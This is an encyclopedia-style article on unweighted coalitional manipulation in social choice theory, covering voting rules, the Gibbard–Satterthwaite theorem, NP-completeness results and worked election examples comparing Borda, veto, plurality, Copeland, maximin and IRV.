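# Unweighted coalitional manipulation of voting rules

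## Voting rules, strategic votes and hard problems

Unweighted coalitional manipulation (UCM) is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The problem is to decide whether a group of voters, who each have one equal vote and know how everyone else will vote, can fill in their ballots so that a particular candidate wins. A short calculation is enough under some voting rules, but under others no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

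Menton and Singh (2018) call results on unweighted coalitional manipulation (UCM) "a purer test of a voting system's vulnerability to manipulation" in *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions*. They reason that with equal votes the results depend only on the voting rule, whereas with unequal votes they also depend on how the coalition's weights combine. Judging that claim requires some voting theory and a little theory of computation.

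Worry about insincere voting is much older than either theory. In about 105 CE, the Roman senate was split between acquittal, banishment and death in a murder trial. The senator Pliny the Younger led the largest bloc, which favoured acquittal, and persuaded the senate to hold a single three-way vote that his bloc stood to win. The senators who wanted death expected an acquittal, so they voted for banishment. In the eighteenth century, when the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda was told that voters could exploit his voting method, he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men".

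### Rankings, profiles and rules

An election consists of candidates and voters. Each voter submits a ranking, which lists all the candidates from best to worst without ties. A profile is the whole collection of rankings, one per voter. A voting rule is a procedure that takes any profile and returns a winner, or several winners if candidates tie. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, give a small profile with eleven voters, a simplified version of one that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1788:

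| 4 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | Paul | Paul | James |
| Paul | James | Peter | Peter |
| James | Peter | James | Paul |

Positional scoring rules give each candidate points according to their place on each ballot. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. Veto gives one point for every place except the last, so the winner is the candidate whom the fewest voters put last. Borda gives m − 1 points for first place among m candidates, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0.

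Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first places and elects whichever of them more voters prefer. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), called single transferable vote (STV) in older papers, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, until one candidate is left. Under Bucklin, a candidate's score is the smallest k such that more than half the voters place the candidate in their top k, and the lowest score wins.

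The other rules needed here are based on head-to-head contests, which compare two candidates by how many voters prefer each to the other.

- **Copeland** gives a candidate a point for every opponent beaten and, in most versions, some fraction of a point for a draw.
- **Maximin** scores a candidate by the worst of these contests, that is, by the smallest number of voters who prefer the candidate to any one opponent.
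- **Ranked pairs** goes through the contests from the largest majority to the smallest and locks in each result unless it contradicts those already locked. The candidate at the top of the finished order wins.
- **Schulze** uses chains of contests in which each candidate beats the next. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and x finishes ahead of y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than any chain from y back to x. The winner is a candidate whom nobody finishes ahead of.

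On the eleven ballots above, these rules disagree.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places: Paul 5, Peter 4, James 2 | Paul |
| Veto | last places: Paul 2, Peter 3, James 6 | Paul |
| Borda | points: Paul 14, Peter 12, James 7 | Paul |
| Plurality with runoff | Peter beats Paul 6–5 in the runoff | Peter |
| IRV | James goes out, his two ballots pass to Peter, 6–5 | Peter |
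| Bucklin | top-two places: Paul 9, Peter 8, James 5 | Paul and Peter tie |
| Copeland | opponents beaten: Peter 2, Paul 1, James 0 | Peter |
| Maximin | worst contest: Peter 6, Paul 5, James 2 | Peter |
| Ranked pairs | Paul over James, Peter over Paul, Peter over James | Peter |
| Schulze | no chain of wins leads to Peter | Peter |

The Bucklin tie arises because six ballots make a majority, nobody has six first places, and both men pass six once second places count. Some versions of the rule break such a tie in favor of the candidate with the larger count, which would elect Paul. Xia, Conitzer and colleagues omit that step in *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules*.

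Peter beats Paul by 6 to 5 and James by 6 to 5, so he is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Plurality, veto, Borda and Bucklin sometimes do not. The two runoff rules choose Peter here, but they can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner, because a candidate whom every voter ranks second may beat every other candidate head to head and still be eliminated in the first round for having too few first-place votes.

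There may be no Condorcet winner. If we add two voters who rank James first, Peter second and Paul last, Peter beats Paul 8–5, Paul beats James 9–4, and James beats Peter 7–6, so the majorities form a cycle. The four head-to-head rules now give different results for the first time. Copeland gives a three-way tie, with one win each. Maximin elects Peter, who gets 6 votes in his worst contest, compared with 5 for Paul and 4 for James in theirs. Ranked pairs locks in Paul over James and then Peter over Paul, and discards James over Peter because it contradicts them, so Peter wins. Schulze also elects Peter, because his chain to James through Paul has strength 8, while James's direct win over him has strength only 7.

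### A false vote that pays

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh illustrate strategic voting with three voters and three candidates a, b and c. The rule is plurality, and ties go to whichever name comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 will put a first and voter 2 will put b first. Voter 3 likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes sincerely, each candidate has one vote and the tie-break elects a, the candidate she likes least. If she puts b first instead, b wins two votes to one.

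In the literature, manipulation means reporting a false ranking to one's own advantage, and the term carries no moral judgment of the voter. Conitzer and Walsh still see reasons to mind it. They point out that a candidate with wide support can lose merely because voters expect others not to back her, and that voters who know less about the likely result cast less effective ballots.

A few voters can often elect a candidate they prefer when none of them could do so alone. In the eleven-voter profile, Paul wins under plurality with 5 votes to Peter's 4. James's two supporters prefer Peter to Paul. If one switches to Peter, the result is a 5–5 tie. If both switch, Peter wins 6–5.

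### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope for a better rule under which a false ranking never pays. Theorists call such a rule strategyproof. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no acceptable rule of this kind exists, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, in papers of 1973 and 1975. In the form that Conitzer and Walsh give, the theorem concerns any rule that always returns exactly one winner, with at least three candidates and with voters free to submit any ranking whatever. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

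1. It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose favourite wins on every profile.
2. It is imposing: there is a candidate who wins on no profile.
3. It is manipulable: on some profile, some voter gets a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

The version in *The Geometry of Manipulation* is slightly stronger. It drops the second property and requires only that at least three candidates be able to win, so it still applies if one of four candidates can never win. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a broader theorem that, except in trivial cases, no set of rules for a game can guarantee every player, whatever her preferences, a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do.

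Each condition is needed. With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, since a vote for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. Limiting the possible rankings can also allow a strategyproof rule. Suppose an odd number of voters must choose a tax rate, and the median of their favourite rates wins. Suppose also that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes rates less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. A voter whose favourite lies below the median can shift the result only by naming a rate above it, which moves the outcome further from what she wants. But nobody can make voters' real preferences single-peaked.

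Randomization only partly avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategyproof randomized rule must be a lottery over rules, each of which either depends on at most one voter's ballot or has at most two possible winners. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its top candidate is strategyproof, but few electorates would accept it. If a rule sometimes returns ties, a fixed tie-breaking order ensures a single winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies to the rule combined with its tie-break.

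So every rule in the table above, once it has a tie-break, is manipulable when there are three or more candidates. The theorem does not measure how often. A rule counts as manipulable whether a false vote helps on one profile among billions or on almost all of them. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues later showed that, with three candidates, a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners. Manipulable profiles therefore cannot be vanishingly rare under a reasonable rule, but they can still be much more common under one rule than another. Rules can be compared by the number of profiles on which a false vote helps, the number of voters needed to change a result, or the work it takes to find the right false votes.

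### Easy problems and hard ones

That work is measured in steps of computation. With m candidates, a manipulator has m! possible rankings, which is 6 for three candidates, 3,628,800 for ten and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen. Trying them all is impractical beyond a modest m, so the question is whether a faster method exists.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. The input here is the list of candidates and ballots. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have an efficient method. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has evidence that one can check efficiently, whether or not one can find it efficiently. A standard example is the satisfiability problem. The question is whether one can set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds,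 where a condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Checking one setting is quick, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to search.

UCM is in NP for every rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time. Given the coalition's proposed ballots, we can add them to the other ballots and run the rule to check whether the coalition's preferred candidate wins.

The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and satisfiability is one of them. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but an NP-completeness result is usually taken to mean that no method solves every instance of the problem efficiently.

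Researchers show that a new problem belongs in this group with a reduction, an efficient translation of a problem already known to be hard into the new one. For voting, they turn an arbitrary satisfiability puzzle into an election, with candidates standing for variables and conditions, so that the manipulators can succeed exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Any fast method for finding winning ballots would then also solve satisfiability quickly. The translation must go in this direction because translating the voting problem into satisfiability would only show that the voting problem is no harder than satisfiability, which already follows from its being in NP.

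### The proposal of 1989

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, applied computational complexity to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result that every reasonable voting rule is open to false votes in principle. They argued that a rule may still be safe in practice if a profitable false vote is too hard to compute. Their model was cryptography, where the intended reader should be able to decipher a message easily but an eavesdropper should not. A voting rule should likewise be easy to use but hard to abuse. Not every rule is easy to use, because for some, including one due to John Kemeny, even working out who has won is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

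In this model, the manipulator already knows all the other ballots and has only to decide whether some ranking of her own would make her candidate win. This is easy under many familiar rules, including plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin, because a simple greedy procedure builds the ballot one place at a time.

Under second-order Copeland, each candidate's score is the sum of the Copeland scores of the opponents that candidate has beaten. Chess federations have used the same sum, or something close to it, to break ties in tournaments. The winner is easy to compute, but a successful ballot is hard to find because the manipulator's choices interact. When she ranks one rival above another, she may give the first rival a win, which raises the score of everyone who has beaten that rival. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot is NP-complete by reducing a version of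 satisfiability to a problem about the last round of a tournament, and that problem to manipulating an election.

They were careful not to overstate this result. When there are few enough candidates, the manipulator can try every ranking. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, so it does not establish how many elections are hard to manipulate, just as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not establish how many are manipulable. Their manipulator was also a single voter, and a single vote seldom decides an election. Unweighted coalitional manipulation (UCM) asks the same question about k voters who plan their ballots together.

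## The problem, and one election worked through under six rules

Unweighted coalitional manipulation (UCM) is a separate problem for each voting rule, so researchers speak of UCM under Borda or UCM under maximin. For a given rule, the problem is as follows.

- **Input:** the candidates, one of whom is called a; the fixed votes, which are the complete rankings of all the voters outside the coalition; and the number k of manipulators.
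- **Question:** are there k rankings, one for each manipulator, that make a win when the rule counts them together with the fixed votes?

Bartholdi and colleagues posed the k = 1 case of this problem in 1989. Formally the answer is only yes or no, but when it is yes, the method used to find it usually also produces the manipulators' ballots.

### What the definition takes for granted

UCM assumes that a coalition has already formed and that all its members vote as agreed. Durand (2025) acknowledges in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* that the idea of coalitional manipulation can be criticized because coordination is difficult in practice and members cannot hold one another to an agreement. Researchers study coalitions anyway because a single vote seldom decides a large election, as Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm point out in *How many candidates are needed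 to make elections hard to manipulate?*

Since all votes count equally, the input describes the coalition only by its size. If votes had weights, the input would also have to list each manipulator's weight.

Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010), in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, treat finding the smallest sufficient k as a separate problem, unweighted coalitional optimization. Under a positional scoring rule, if k manipulators can succeed, any larger number can too, because each extra manipulator can rank a first, and no rival then gains more points from her ballot than a does. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, show by an example that Copeland lacks this property. If two rivals are tied in their head-to-head contest, one more ballot has to break the tie, and the rival who wins may overtake a.

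The coalition also knows every fixed vote exactly. Conitzer and Walsh call this a strong assumption that is only roughly true outside extreme circumstances. Conitzer and colleagues defend it for proofs of hardness. Exact knowledge is a special case of uncertainty, in which one set of ballots has probability 1, so a problem that is hard with exact knowledge is also hard in any model of uncertainty that includes this case. The argument does not work for easy problems. A coalition with only an opinion poll lacks the input for a fast method that needs every ballot, so a rule that is easy to manipulate in this model may be harder to manipulate in practice.

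The next assumption is that the coalition cares only whether a wins. A real coalition that cannot elect its favourite would like to elect its second choice, but the input omits the manipulators' true rankings because they would add almost nothing to the computation. A coalition that likes a best, then b, then c can check whether a can win, then b, then c. With m candidates, it needs at most m checks to find the best result it can get.

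Conitzer and colleagues extend this to coalitions whose members disagree. If the members will accept any candidate they all prefer to the one who would win if they voted sincerely, they can check in turn whether they can elect each such candidate. Any richer theory of what voters want must also include coalitions that value one candidate at 1 and all others at 0. The only sensible aim for such a coalition is to elect that candidate, so the general problem is at least as hard as electing one chosen candidate.

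Because the problem leaves out the manipulators' true rankings, the ballots that elect a may be their sincere ones, in which case nobody has misreported anything. Conitzer and Walsh concede that the word "manipulation" is then debatable, but they keep it because it has become standard.

In the destructive variant, the coalition wants to stop a particular candidate from winning, whoever wins instead. A method for the constructive problem also solves this one, by testing whether the coalition can make any of the other candidates win. Destructive manipulation is therefore never much harder than constructive manipulation, and it can be much easier. In *Skating System Unveiled*, Horn, Nüsken and colleagues (2025) studied the rule that decides each dance in a ballroom final. They proved that with weighted votes, electing a chosen couple is NP-complete even with four couples, whereas stopping one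 takes polynomial time. They left open how hard it is to elect a chosen couple when all votes count equally.

The problem also needs a convention for ties. In the co-winner version, the coalition succeeds if a finishes first, alone or tied. In the unique-winner version, a must finish first alone, which amounts to breaking every tie against the coalition. The destructive problem also has two versions, in which the coalition tries to keep a candidate either from winning alone or from winning at all. The choice of version can change the answer for a particular election, and under some rules it also changes how hard the problem is.

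### Five voters and four candidates

Suppose that three voters have fixed votes and two manipulators want a to win.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | b > c > a > d |
| 2 (fixed) | c > b > a > d |
| 3 (fixed) | b > a > c > d |
| 4 and 5 (manipulators) | true ranking a > b > c > d |

**Borda.** With four candidates, a ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. From the fixed votes, b gets 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points, c gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, a gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and d gets none.

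| Ballots counted | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed votes only | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Fixed votes and two sincere ballots | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixed votes and two ballots a > d > c > b | 10 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Sincere ballots elect b by 12 points to 10. The manipulators already rank a first, so they cannot give a any more points, but they can stop giving b two points each. They can safely give those points to d, who starts from zero and ends with only 4. If both manipulators cast a > d > c > b, a wins alone with 10 points. Other pairs of ballots also work, as long as both put a first and together they give b at most one point and c at most three. One manipulator alone fails because a could reach only 7 points and b already has 8.

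**Veto.** All three fixed voters rank d last. If the manipulators vote sincerely, they do the same, and a, b and c tie with no last places. If one manipulator ranks b last and the other ranks c last, a wins alone, because a has no last places, b and c have one each, and d has three. The two have to coordinate, because if both rank b last, a still ties with c. A single manipulator could break the tie with only one of the two rivals.

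**Plurality.** Among the fixed votes, b has two first places and c has one. If both manipulators put a first, a and b tie with two points each. The manipulators cannot do better, because a plurality ballot adds a point to one candidate and takes nothing from the others. Their sincere ballots already produce this tie.

**Copeland and maximin.** In this table of the head-to-head contests, each score gives the first-named candidate's votes first, and the manipulators rank a first.

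| Contest | Fixed votes | With two manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0–3 | b wins 3–2 |
| a against c | 1–2 | a wins 3–2 |
| a against d | 3–0 | a wins 5–0 |
| b against c | 2–1 | c wins 3–2 if both rank c above b; otherwise b wins |
| b against d | 3–0 | b wins, by 3–2 at least |
| c against d | 3–0 | c wins, by 3–2 at least |

Under Copeland, a beats c and d and scores 2. The manipulators cannot stop b from beating a and d, so b scores at least 2. If the manipulators voted sincerely, b would also beat c and win with 3. If they both rank c above b, c beats b and d and also scores 2. Then a, b and c tie, so a cannot win alone.

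Under maximin, a scores 2, its vote count against b. Candidate b cannot fall below 2, because voters 1 and 3 prefer b to c. With sincere ballots, b scores 3 and wins. If both manipulators rank c above b, b falls to 2. Candidate c also scores 2, from its contest with a, so the outcome is again a three-way tie.

**IRV.** The two manipulators can each choose from 24 rankings, which makes 300 different pairs of ballots, but no pair elects a. Voters 1 and 3 put b first, so b has at least two of the five ballots in every round. While three or more candidates remain, b can be last or tied for last only if each of the others also has at least two ballots, which would take at least six in total. So b always reaches the final two. If the other finalist is a, b wins at least 3 to 2 because voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer b.

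The next table shows, for each rule, the best result two manipulators can get for candidate a and the smallest coalition that could put a in first place.

| Rule | Result with sincere ballots | Best result for a with two manipulators | Fewest manipulators for a to tie or win | Fewest for a to win alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | b wins | a wins alone | 2 | 2 |
| Veto | a, b and c tie | a wins alone | 0 | 2 |
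| Plurality | a and b tie | a ties with b | 2 | 3 |
| Copeland | b wins | a ties with b and c | 2 | 3 |
| Maximin | b wins | a ties with b and c | 2 | 3 |
| IRV | b wins | a loses | 3 | 4 |

With a third manipulator, a has three first places to b's two and wins under plurality. The third vote also ties a and b 3–3 head to head. If all three manipulators cast a > d > c > b, that tie is enough for a to win alone under maximin and under Copeland with half a point for a draw. Under IRV, a and b only tie 3–3 in the final round, so a needs a fourth manipulator, who gives a an outright majority of the seven ballots.

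Every row has the same fixed votes and the same goal for the manipulators, and all votes count equally. Only the voting rule differs, which is what Menton and Singh meant when they called UCM a purer test. But one election is not enough to rank the rules. If the fixed votes were instead b > c > d > a, c > d > b > a and d > b > c > a, two manipulators could make a win alone under plurality, since each rival has only one first place. Under Borda they would need four. Under veto, the easiest rule for the coalition in the first election, they would need twelve, because a starts with three last places and each rival must end up with at least four. Both elections have so few candidates that finding the manipulators' ballots is easy, so they show only what a coalition can achieve.

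### Stopping b, and why it might be a mistake

Now suppose that the two manipulators in the first election only want to stop b from winning. If both vote c > a > d > b, b loses under all six rules, so the answer to the destructive problem is "yes" under each of them, including IRV, where the same two voters cannot elect a. Under plurality and IRV, c has three of the five first places. Under Copeland and maximin, c beats every other candidate head to head. Under Borda, c has 12 points, and a and b have 8 each. Under veto, a and c tie with no last places.

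But the manipulators' true ranking is a > b > c > d, and under five of the six rules this plan elects c, so they would replace their second choice with their third. This is a success in the destructive problem, and also in UCM if the named candidate is c. Whether a profile gives anyone a reason to vote insincerely depends on the true rankings.

### Profiles that some coalition could exploit

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, defines manipulability for a profile of sincere rankings and a rule that always returns a single winner, using a tie-break if necessary. The profile is coalitionally manipulable (CM) under the rule if some voters who all prefer a particular candidate to the current winner could make that candidate win by changing their ballots. Other voters who prefer that candidate may leave their ballots unchanged.

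The test for a CM profile differs from UCM in that the coalition is not named in advance and can be any size, and the new winner can be any candidate. But the test also takes everyone's true ranking as input, and a change does not count if it makes any participant worse off.

We can still test whether a profile is CM by asking a series of UCM questions. Let w be the sincere winner. For each other candidate x, the question is whether the voters who prefer x to w, acting as the manipulators, can make x win when all other ballots stay fixed, under the rule's own tie-breaking. The profile is CM if the answer is "yes" for at least one x. Including every voter who prefers x does no harm, since any who aren't needed can vote sincerely. With m candidates there are only m − 1 questions, so a fast method for UCM under a rule is also a fast test for CM profiles.

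In the five-voter election, take all five rankings as sincere and suppose that ties go to the first name in the alphabet.

| Rule | Sincere winner | Voters who can change the result | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | b | 4 and 5, with a > d > c > b | a |
| Veto | a, on the tie-break | 1, with b > c > d > a | b, on the tie-break |
| Plurality | a, on the tie-break | 2, by putting b first | b |
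| Copeland | b | 4 and 5, with a > d > c > b | a, on the tie-break |
| Maximin | b | 4 and 5, with a > d > c > b | a, on the tie-break |
| IRV | b | nobody | none |

Under plurality and veto, the voters who can gain by manipulating are ones whose ballots were held fixed in the UCM problem. For example, voter 2 likes c best, but c has no chance under plurality, and by switching to b she prevents a from winning. The profile is not CM under IRV, where b wins. Only voters 4 and 5 prefer a to b, and they cannot elect a. Only voter 2 prefers c to b, and she cannot elect c alone. Nobody prefers d to b. Voters 4 and 5 could elect c, as they did when their goal was to stop b, but both prefer b to c.

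If ties went to b, the profile would no longer be CM under plurality, Copeland or maximin, but it would still be CM under Borda and veto, where voters 4 and 5 can make candidate a win outright.

According to Durand, a CM profile is a weakness before an election, because strategic voters could exploit it. After the election, it gives sincere voters a reason to regret their ballots, since some of them could have had a winner they preferred by voting differently. A rule's CM rate is the share of profiles that are CM under it, so it measures how often either problem arises.

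## What voter weights add, and what is left without them

Menton and Singh call UCM a purer test than weighted coalitional manipulation (WCM), in which some votes count for more than others, because the answer to WCM depends on the weights as well as the rule. We can test this argument by fixing the rule, the nonmanipulators' votes and the coalition's total weight, and changing only how that weight is divided among the manipulators.

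### Votes that count more than once

Weights are positive whole numbers. Xia and colleagues treat a vote of weight w as w ordinary votes with the same ranking. A manipulator of weight 8 therefore has to cast all 8 votes with the same ranking.

Weighted votes are common in companies, where shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. *Dichotomy for Voting Systems* (Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2005) gives two examples from American government. The counties of New York State outside New York City used to govern themselves by weighted voting, usually because their localities differed in size. The Electoral College comes close to a weighted vote, since nearly every state casts its electoral votes as a block. *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang) notes that in a parliament, a party whose members always vote together acts as one voter whose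 weight is its number of seats.

### Dividing a coalition in two

In a veto election with candidates a, b and c, one fixed voter has weight 5 and ranks a last. The manipulators have a total weight of 12 and want a to win. None of them should rank a last, so each must rank b or c last.

| Weights of the manipulators | Last-place weight of a | Last-place weight of b | Last-place weight of c | Winner |
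|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | a |
| 8, 2 and 2 (best split) | 5 | 8 | 4 | c |
| twelve voters of weight 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | a |

Candidate a wins only if b and c each get a last-place weight above 5, which requires a 6–6 split. The first coalition can put its heaviest member against b and the other two against c. The second coalition cannot split evenly, because the side without the weight-8 voter has at most 4. Twelve equal voters can split six and six. The rule, the fixed vote and the total power are the same in every row, so the different result in the second row comes from the weights alone, as Menton and Singh would expect.

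This example is a small case of an NP-completeness proof. The proof starts from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers with an even total W can be divided into two groups that each add up to W/2. Conitzer and Walsh turn any such list into a veto election with three candidates. One fixed voter has weight W − 1 and ranks a last. Each number w on the list becomes a manipulator of weight 2w, so the coalition's total weight is 2W.

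- **If the list divides evenly,** the manipulators from one group rank b last and those from the other group rank c last. Each rival then has a last-place weight of W, and a wins with W − 1.
- **If the list does not divide evenly,** every division leaves one group with a total of W/2 − 1 or less. The rival whom that group ranks last has a last-place weight of at most W − 2, which is less than a's, so a loses.

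The manipulators can therefore elect a exactly when the list splits into two parts with equal sums, so a fast method for WCM under veto would also solve PARTITION. The coalitions in the table come from the lists 3, 2, 1 and 4, 1, 1. Ties make no difference, because a's last-place weight is odd and each rival's is even. Proposed ballots can be checked quickly, as with UCM, so the problem is in NP and, by the reduction from PARTITION, NP-complete.

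Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra point out that the fixed voter must be a single voter of weight W − 1, rather than W − 1 voters of weight 1, because a reduction has to be efficient relative to the length of the puzzle it translates. Writing the number one million takes seven digits, but listing a million separate votes takes a million entries. Some earlier proofs by Conitzer and his co-authors listed the votes separately and were therefore technically incorrect, but using heavy votes easily repairs them.

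### When unequal weights are a real obstacle

PARTITION is hard only if the numbers can be very large. Otherwise, we can list the possible totals by adding the manipulators one at a time. With weights 8, 2 and 2, the possible totals against b are 0 and 8 after the first voter, then 0, 2, 8 and 10, and finally 0, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 12. The total needed, 6, is missing. With weights 6, 4 and 2, it appears as soon as we add the first voter. The number of steps is at most about the number of manipulators times their total weight. A hundred shareholders with ten million shares between them would need about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. But if the weights had thirty digits each, the list could become far too long.

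Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, looked for difficult cases by generating weighted veto elections with three candidates and solving them with a number-partitioning program. When the fixed voters chose at random whom to rank last, the program needed almost no search, even when the coalition was only just large enough to matter. The problem became difficult when all the fixed voters ranked the coalition's candidate last and the manipulators had exactly twice their weight, so that the candidate could win only if the coalition split its weight exactly in half. This is nearly the election that the PARTITION proof constructs. The weights also had to be as large as about 2 to the power of the number of manipulators, or roughly a thousand for ten manipulators and a quadrillion for fifty. Adding one fixed voter who chose at random made these elections easy again,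 provided that her weight was similar to a manipulator's.

The difficulty also disappears if voters can divide their weight among several rankings. Xia and colleagues gave an efficient method for this case that works for every positional scoring rule. The voter of weight 8 could then put 6 against b and 2 against c, and a would win. When votes are indivisible, a rounded version of the method either determines that the coalition cannot succeed or finds winning ballots for a slightly larger coalition. It adds at most m − 2 manipulators when there are m candidates, so at most one when there are three, and each weighs at most half as much as the heaviest original member. In the example, adding a voter of weight 2 who ranks c last is enough to elect a.

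### Which rules are hard with weights

Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra determined the complexity of WCM for every positional scoring rule. For any fixed number of candidates, WCM is in P if all places below first earn the same number of points, and NP-complete otherwise. The only easy rules are therefore plurality, rescaled versions of plurality, and the trivial rule under which all candidates always tie. The hard cases need at least three candidates, because with two there is only one place below first.

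Plurality is easy because the manipulators all rank a first and have no points to distribute among the rivals. Under any other scoring rule, they must also decide which rivals get the higher remaining positions.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* proves the result for Borda with three candidates by another reduction from PARTITION. The same two lists illustrate it. Suppose two fixed votes of weight 17 rank the candidates b > c > a and c > b > a, so each rival has 51 points and a has none. The list 3, 2, 1 gives manipulators of weight 18, 12 and 6. They all rank a first, which gives a 72 points, and each must put a rival second, which gives that rival one point per unit of weight. If the voter of weight 18 puts b second and the other two put c second, both rivals finish with 69 points and a wins. The list 4, 1, 1 gives weights of 24, 6 and 6.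 Whichever rival the heaviest voter puts second then has at least 75 points, so a loses. Thirty-six manipulators of weight 1 could make a win, since eighteen could put each rival second.

So veto and Borda have the same complexity classification when votes have weights, but not when they don't. Without weights, a coalition can find its ballots quickly under veto however many candidates there are, whereas under Borda the problem is NP-complete even for two manipulators. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, proved that UCM is in P for every scoring rule that uses at most a fixed number of different point values, however many candidates stand. Veto uses two values, while Borda uses as many as there are candidates. They conjecture that for some scoring rules outside their theorem, UCM is harder than the problems in P but easier than the NP-complete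 ones.

Among scoring rules, weights hide differences that appear when votes have equal weight, which supports Menton and Singh. The comparison is less one-sided once we include other rules. This table combines results from Conitzer and colleagues with those collected by Conitzer and Walsh. The second column gives the number of candidates at which WCM becomes NP-complete, and the third gives the smallest coalition for which UCM is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited.

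| Rule | WCM: hard from | UCM: hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | never | never |
| Schulze | no fixed number | never |
| Veto | 3 candidates | never |
| Plurality with runoff | 3 candidates | never |
| Bucklin | 3 candidates | never |
| Borda | 3 candidates | 2 manipulators |
| IRV | 3 candidates | 1 manipulator |
| Copeland | 4 candidates | 2 manipulators, in most versions |
| Maximin | 4 candidates | 2 manipulators |
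| Ranked pairs | 5 candidates | 1 manipulator |

The order of difficulty differs between the two columns. Ranked pairs is among the hardest rules to manipulate in the UCM column, but with weights it becomes hard only at a higher number of candidates than any other rule in the table. Bucklin is easy to manipulate without weights but hard with them once there are at least three candidates.

The results in the second column depend on the voting rule as well as the weights, since the same weighted coalition can face a hard problem under one rule and an easy one under another. The difference often depends on whether the coalition's members ever need to cast different ballots. Conitzer and colleagues proved that under Copeland and maximin with three candidates, if a weighted coalition can succeed, it can do so with everyone casting the same ballot, so it only has to try the six possible rankings.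 This is no longer true with four candidates. In their Copeland example, the fixed votes settle every head-to-head contest except one between two rivals, and candidate a wins alone only if the coalition makes that contest an exact tie.

Weights also affect the destructive problem differently under different rules. Conitzer and colleagues found that with weighted votes and three candidates, deciding whether a coalition can stop a particular candidate is easy under plurality, veto, Borda, Copeland and maximin, but NP-complete under IRV. Suppose the coalition wants to stop h, who has 23 first places, while the two other candidates have 18 each. If either of them is eliminated first, that candidate's ballots pass to h, who then wins. The coalition must therefore lift both of them above h in the first round. Manipulators with weights of 6, 4 and 2 can add 6 to each and eliminate h, but manipulators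 with weights of 8, 2 and 2 cannot.

### Counting the ballots of equal voters

With equal votes, none of these three-candidate problems is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm gave the reason in a short argument. When manipulators have equal votes, it does not matter who casts which ballot, only how many of them cast each ranking. With m candidates there are m! rankings, so a plan for k manipulators is a way of sharing k identical ballots among m! kinds. Conitzer and Walsh give the number of such plans as

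C(k + m! − 1, m! − 1),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With two manipulators and three candidates, this is C(7, 5) = 21. There are six plans in which both cast the same ranking and fifteen in which they cast different ones.

For a fixed number of candidates m, the number of voting plans available to k manipulators with equal weights grows no faster than k to the power m! − 1. If the winner can be computed in polynomial time, the coalition can also try every plan in polynomial time. The argument does not work with unequal weights, because it then matters which manipulator casts which ballot. If all the weights differ, there are (m!)ᵏ plans, which is exponential in k.

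| Candidates | Rankings | Plans for 10 equal manipulators | Plans for 100 equal manipulators | Plans for 10 manipulators with different weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3,003 | 96,560,646 | 60,466,176 |
| 4 | 24 | 92,561,040 | about 5 × 10²⁴ | about 6.3 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 120 | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10⁶⁴ | about 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

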